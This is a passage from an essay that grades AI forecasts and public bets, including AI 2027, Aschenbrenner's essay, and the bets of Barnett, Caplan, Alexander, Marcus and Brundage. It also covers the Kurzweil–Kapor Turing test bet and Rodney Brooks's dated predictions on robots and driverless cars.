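Steve Newman thinks the average hides the most important number. In spring 2026 he argued that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI achieves in the world. The scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research, and the authors had given themselves 17% on that.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from their revised starting point, and Newman corrected his article. The two also said that revenue is closely connected with AI's real usefulness and had by then overtaken the scenario's figure. Newman agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was still very low compared with what the benchmark scores seemed to imply. He takes this as a sign that businesses find AI hard to use, or that the tests miss many of its weaknesses.

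Newman's more lasting objection is that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect slower, messier progress make similar predictions for the years we can grade. Their predictions diverge only once AI is close to human level at everything. A commenter on the October check-in likewise said that their expectations began to differ from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when the scenario has AI start doing AI research with little human help. On this view, most of the successes so far have a likelihood ratio near 1 and provide little evidence on who is right about the takeoff.

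Lifland thinks there will be plenty of evidence before then, though people will need to interpret it carefully. Newman first wrote that the two views "do not diverge" before that point, then softened this to "do not diverge much". Other forecasters' records partly support Lifland. Todd finds *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months, while superforecasters and most experts expected slower progress. So not everyone who doubted the scenario shared its predictions for 2026. METR's November finding is even more relevant because it concerns the mechanism behind the takeoff. It doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, but it should have surprised anyone who expected AI to give researchers little help.

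### Grades from outside

An independent tracker run from Hamburg follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Predictions that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of the full list, but 87% if we leave out those that were emerging or not yet testable. The scenario therefore looks mediocre or excellent depending on which predictions are counted.

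The tracker's maintainer sees a pattern of risks arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Most capability predictions, such as the SWE-bench score, were running late. But Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unknown software security flaws on its own. In the scenario, a model does this in early 2027. The maintainer calls the real finding about a year early, though nine or ten months is closer.

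The early arrival of the security risk is important, but the pattern is less clear than it sounds. Finding security flaws is itself a capability, and the comparison is between a result from spring 2026 and a benchmark from summer 2025. AI progress may have sped up in between, or AI may be better at hacking than at other work. The tracker also marks only four predictions as behind, which seems inconsistent with the statement that most capability predictions are late. Some of the late ones may be among the 13 marked "emerging", a label that doesn't show whether a prediction is on time.

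People have similar arguments about "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a race between the US and China. A scorecard published two years later rated three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The essay has done best on investment, which grew faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

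Graders found Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast harder to judge. He predicted that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, one grader called this the essay's clearest miss because the most generous figure was $60 billion. The two-year scorecard also described revenue as behind, putting OpenAI and Anthropic at about $45 billion together that spring. A reader replied to the first grader that an error of less than a factor of two didn't seem bad, especially with months to go, and the grader softened the wording. The two companies' combined rate then reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. The forecast therefore came true almost on time if it covers the whole industry, but if it refers to a single company, even Anthropic was still well short in September.

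Aschenbrenner predicted that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept their best methods secret. This is the only prediction the scorecard marks as wrong, because Chinese companies were releasing such models only three to six months behind the leaders. Some readers thought "wrong" was too strong, because the free models still trailed and investors were paying enormous sums for a share in the leading companies. Both sides accept that there is a gap, but they disagree about whether Aschenbrenner meant that rivals would be unable to catch up or only that they would stay behind.

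The scorecard uses the first meaning because the essay's policy advice depends on it. If rivals can download a nearly equal model within months, guarding American laboratories' secrets only delays their access to the technology. Under a rule set in advance, a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict.

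## How have public bets and sceptics' dated predictions turned out?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues grade their own scenario, and readers still argue about what Aschenbrenner meant. A bet reduces both problems because the two sides have to agree on the wording before anyone knows the result, and they usually name a judge. The loser pays, so each side has a reason to object if the other reinterprets the terms.

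A bet is a poor measure of how strongly someone believes a claim, because the odds only set a break-even point:

break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + opponent's stake)

Someone who stakes $500 against $1,500 should expect to gain if their chance of winning is above 25%, so if they accept the bet, we can't tell whether they put that chance at 30% or 90%. People also bet to show that they take their own views seriously, and may accept slightly unfavourable odds to do so.

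Bets also work badly for catastrophes, because nobody can collect after the end of the world. Readers of Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* discussed having the sceptic pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky, who pays him if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Suppose the sceptic pays $100 now and gets $200 back in seven years if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair for a pessimist who gives catastrophe a 50% chance. But the pessimist would do better to borrow the $100 from a bank at 5% a year and owe only $141.

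Another approach is to bet on a smaller catastrophe. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world's yearly output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the chance of either outcome is 17%. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take average growth of about 7.2% a year. Caplan judges the result himself, but he has to pay if it is even plausible that output crossed either threshold.

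### Seven conditions for short timelines

In April 2022, a forum post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. They offered to bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by January 1, 2026:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator
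- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- A company uses more than 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing, to train one model
- A robot washes dishes in an ordinary dishwasher and puts them away, nearly as fast as a person and without breakages
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

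One reader, Tomás B., took the bet at even odds, $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version that runs to 2030, staking $1,500 against Barnett's $500. Barnett said he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 version, which was consistent with taking it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

The terms carefully specified how to price computing power, what counted as cheating on a benchmark, and whom to email if the parties disagreed about a robot, but the conditions were much easier to meet than Barnett had realised. After a big improvement on MATH, he downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many needed only routine substitution into a formula. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from GPT-2, a small, old model, so it was little evidence of what larger ones could do. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026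 and 25% for 2030.

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu that December. Both did so well before AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025.

In a retrospective, Barnett wrote that it had been a bad bet even for someone with long timelines. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% was less impressive than it sounded. The computing condition would be met if the existing trend of doubling every six months continued for another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla threshold was lower than he had intended. He still thought they had been right about the condition involving dishes.

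Some readers had doubted from the start that the bet answered the post, because a person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept an even bet on it. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should give those conditions a much higher chance than 30%. This reply works for the exams and the mathematics but less well for the robot and the car, because, as one reader pointed out, an AI could take over governments without being able to wash a dish.

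### Caplan's economics exams

By January 2023, Barnett was betting on the other side. Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm and graded it a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argues that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looks like mass hysteria.

By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. Barnett, who paid his $500 in advance, wins $500 if the AI earns an A on at least five. If he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

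Two months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on. According to Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, it scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A, and would have come fourth in the class. Caplan wrote that a C that year or a B in three years would not have surprised him, and that he would have put the chance of an A by 2029 at 50%. He worried that the exam had got into GPT-4's training data from his blog, but friends who knew the field assured him that it hadn't.

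He didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That figure is reasonable if an AI has about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. With p for that chance, and treating the exams as independent, Barnett wins with probability:

p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p) = 0.53 + 0.35 = 0.89

Barnett graded the same exam in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave GPT-4 an A, but he wasn't yet sure it could win the bet. AI is now far better than GPT-4, so Caplan will almost certainly lose.

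Winning the bet would not show that AI can do an economist's job. A commenter on the original bet objected that exam results have little to do with the skills people need at work, and the terms include no test of this.

### Did Scott Alexander win in three months or three years?

In 2022, image generators were bad at compositionality, or combining parts in the right way. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought truly solving them might require human-level AI.

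They bet $100 on five prompts. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

That September, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted three prompts as correct. The data-labelling company Surge AI then asked ten people to check. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat, but only five accepted the llama with a bell on its tail, and nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that one prompt clearly passed and the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait.

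Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the later scores:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (3 by Alexander's count) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (by Alexander's count) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Gwern ruled that Alexander had won the bet. Alexander had originally written of "a few months", but by the independent graders' standard it took more than a year and a half, so he won only because the deadline was generous.

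The rules also made it easy to pass by luck. A model that drew each picture correctly only 10% of the time would still have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten right. It would pass three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time. Alexander came to think the graders were right to reject the earlier models, which got some pictures right by coincidence. GPT-4o got all five right on its first try, which is much stronger evidence than the bet required.

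In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five odd characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure on a long prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. They agree about what the model can do but disagree about whether its mistakes show a lack of understanding or only a limit on how many details it can track.

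Caplan's exam bet better reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test, because the final test uses his most recent exams rather than one that everybody has seen. Alexander could have reduced the same risk by giving Gwern five more prompts in 2022 to keep secret until 2025.

Marcus also made a new prediction that clear counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in under an hour, which gives a rough idea of what "easy" means.

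### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage has just over a year left. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which they agreed would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

Brundage stakes $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, both for charity. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, and Marcus needs 9%. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both also promise to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity and some reputation.

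A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it yet. Cotra's January forecasts left open whether a task had to have been done already. This rule settles that question, but it requires more guesswork from the judges. The verdicts below are provisional and based on the evidence so far.

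| Task | What bears on it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twist | The film must be too new for the AI to have read about it | Likely |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | Metaculus users gave a similar task 99% by 2030 | Likely |
| Write short biographies of newspaper quality without invented facts | A single invented fact could fail it | Unclear |
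| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve new puzzles in it | Fable needed about 50 hours to finish Pokémon; AI did badly at harder levels of Slay the Spire 2 | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can look up every case cited | Likely |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI has built much larger programs, but imperfectly | Doubtful |
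| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Depends on the judges' taste | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same | Doubtful |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost alone | OpenAI's October proofs, most of them from a single prompt | Arguable |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI has produced huge proofs in Lean | Probably met |

Marcus and Brundage have already changed the last task after a mathematician raised concerns about it. It originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. The judges should now use 20 papers from different areas, with proofs that rely mainly on results already in formal libraries, and the AI has to succeed on all 20. Both bettors published the change three years before the deadline, so it is a clarification rather than an excuse for a failed prediction.

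The discovery task could cause the most disagreement. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would have looked like a revolutionary achievement in 2024, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and a judge might want a discovery about the physical world.

The threshold of eight helps Marcus. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage has to win all eight of the other tasks, including the one that requires bug-free code, which human programmers seldom achieve at that length. If he had a 90% chance on each task and the tasks were independent, he would win the bet 43% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because better models help with all of them. In early January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. AI has improved much faster since then than most forecasters expected,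 but on this evidence Marcus is still ahead.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000 for charity.

GPT-4.5's success in the 2025 experiment does not settle Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, because those conversations lasted only five minutes. In the bet's test, three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer has to fool at least two judges and rank at least as human as two of the three people.

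A two-hour interview gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or ask about its childhood. A model also has to hide what it does better than people, because proving a theorem in ten seconds would show that it is a machine. AI companies have little reason to train models to hide their abilities, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if AI is far more capable by 2029 than he needs it to be.

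### Rodney Brooks's dates

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, and some give a year by which it will happen. The table draws on Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026.

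| Prediction | Brooks's date | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aimed for ten cities by the end of 2026 |
| A driverless taxi in one city that stops anywhere | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something close by the end of 2024 |
| A city closes an area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | No sign of it |
| A laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
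| A robot carries parcels from a van into a house | Laboratory not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| AI's "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A talking assistant with long-term memory of context | Laboratory not before 2023, in use by 2025 | Not yet, according to Brooks |

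Brooks was right about robots and mostly right about self-driving cars, though many people had thought him far too gloomy. He compares his record with 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his reckoning none of those 18 came true on time. Someone who was undecided in 2018 between his view of self-driving cars and the executives' now has good reason to trust his much more.

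In his January summary, Brooks said his predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. Some of this success was easy because of how the predictions are worded. "Not before 2028" is correct if the thing happens in 2040 or never, so it can fail only if progress is fast. In July, Brooks decided seven predictions early. Six were "not before" predictions, and they were right. The seventh, that tourist flights to the edge of space would be taking off more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. But Brooks often judges himself more strictly than his rules require. For example, he says his prediction that a home robot would go on sale "not before 2030" is in danger because nobody has shown one in a laboratory, though a delay can't make that prediction false.

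Waymo's taxi service is the hardest case to judge. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that it "looks and feels like" what he had expected no earlier than 2032. He still does not count his prediction as wrong, because people help the cars. Remote staff give them instructions, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Brooks adds that the cars rarely drop him at his own door.

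These are real differences from what companies promised in 2018. But Brooks's table said only "driverless", and when he wrote it he would probably have used that word for an empty car collecting a passenger in San Francisco. He does count taxis with remote helpers when scoring his prediction about 50 cities, which is right even under that looser rule. It would be fairer to score the 2032 prediction both ways, as a clear miss if remote help is allowed and as open if it isn't.

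He is just as strict when it counts against him. He marks the talking assistant as a failure because language models don't update their memory as they go. A more lenient judge would score it in his favour, because ChatGPT has been able to store facts from earlier conversations since 2024.

The largest gap in Brooks's list is that it has no predictions about programming, mathematics or exams, where AI has improved fastest. Brooks says he expected something big to come from research that already existed in 2017, and got the year right, but had no idea it would be language models. His record is therefore good evidence about machines that work among people, but provides little evidence about how soon AI will do a researcher's job.

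In 2025 he added five predictions for the next decade, which are harder to check than his earlier ones. One says that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, whereas his 2018 prediction about elderly care at least named the jobs the robot had to do.

### Marcus's lists, LeCun's table and a list for 2027

Gary Marcus publishes predictions every year. In *six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That would be good calibration if he meant about 94% by "high confidence", but he graded the predictions himself, and the count doesn't show how easy they were to get right.

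For 2026 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and that household robots would be "all demo and very little product". By his own account, few people would still publicly disagree about AGI, so its absence is weak evidence for his view over other people's. Whether AGI has arrived also depends on how it is defined. His robot prediction matches what Brooks was reporting in July.

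Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a riskier prediction in a January 2022 interview. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4 could answer such questions about a year later.

Because LeCun said "never", his prediction was unusually easy to refute. GPT-4 might have learned the answer to his example, which was public by then, but it could also handle variations on it. Evidently the training text did contain the information, at least by implication. LeCun's wider claim was that language models lack an animal's understanding of the physical world. A correct answer about a table doesn't refute that claim, and the slow progress of household robots fits it fairly well.

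Lunt (2025) wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a list for LessWrong, after reading *AI 2027* and finding its timeline far too fast. The predictions run to the end of 2027, so these verdicts are early.

Some predictions are holding up. AI has not fully automated AI research, and useful humanoid robots have not emerged outside demonstrations, if Brooks is right. Lunt also expected AI to stay on task much longer than before, especially on simple, well-specified work, and METR's time horizons show that it does.

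Three of Lunt's predictions look doubtful. Lunt expected broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau, but there is no such agreement. Lunt also predicted that AI would not meaningfully improve itself, but METR now attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The third prediction was that AI would not substantially speed up software projects, which is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers.

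The prediction that AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" failed on any ordinary reading. The exception could cover a lucky find, but hardly hundreds of solved problems.

One prediction, that "nothing particularly scary happens", is too vague to grade. People will disagree about whether the resignations and warnings of autumn 2026 count as scary, depending on how frightened they already were.

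Lunt's failed prediction about breakthroughs matters most because Lunt had explained the reasoning behind it. Lunt distinguished shallow thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. Lunt argued that language models were terrible at deep thinking because they pass information through a fixed series of layers and keep only a written trace of their reasoning from one word to the next. Lunt didn't count success on Olympiad problems as evidence against this, since models had seen millions of similar problems. But the new code that Moshkovitz described in the Unique Games proof sounds like the kind of connection Lunt thought these models couldn't make. Either Lunt's distinction is wrong or OpenAI's unreleased model works very differently from the models Lunt described.

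### Which losers changed their minds?

Barnett gave the most precise account of how his forecasts changed. After losing his bet, he said his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life. A reader told him this wasn't enough, arguing that the bet was meant to test a claim about dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, and that Barnett should now believe the claim because it had not been disproved.

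Barnett's loss doesn't prove the claim he bet against. He had thought from the start that AI could do well on benchmarks long before it changed the economy, so he would often have lost the bet even if his slow view was right. He kept that view because regulation, war and other obstacles could still delay the effects, but he moved his date by 23 years and thought the single most likely time was the mid-2030s.

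Caplan changed his view of AI completely but kept the bet. He wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, which is too strong. If 5% of new technologies live up to their promises, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate for AI. Suppose a technology that would live up to its promises had a 30% chance of producing an A by March 2023, and an overhyped one had a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). The A would then raise the probability that AI would live up to its promises from 5% to 61%, so Caplan was right to change his view after seeing it.

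Marcus and LeCun kept their wider views after particular examples failed. Both can say that the example stood for a general ability and that AI still lacks it. Marcus named something that should still be true at the end of 2027, so his view can be tested again then. LeCun did not replace his example with a dated prediction, which makes it harder to say what would change his mind.

We know about these mistakes because the people who made them were willing to make specific predictions. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility. A reader replied that making the bet was virtuous, and that few people had wanted to take the other side. Another reader found this odd, since dozens or even hundreds of forum members with short timelines had probably seen the favourable terms. That reader wondered whether those members believed what they said. Barnett's kinder explanation was that hardly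 anyone, including him, had looked at the benchmarks closely enough to see how easy they were.
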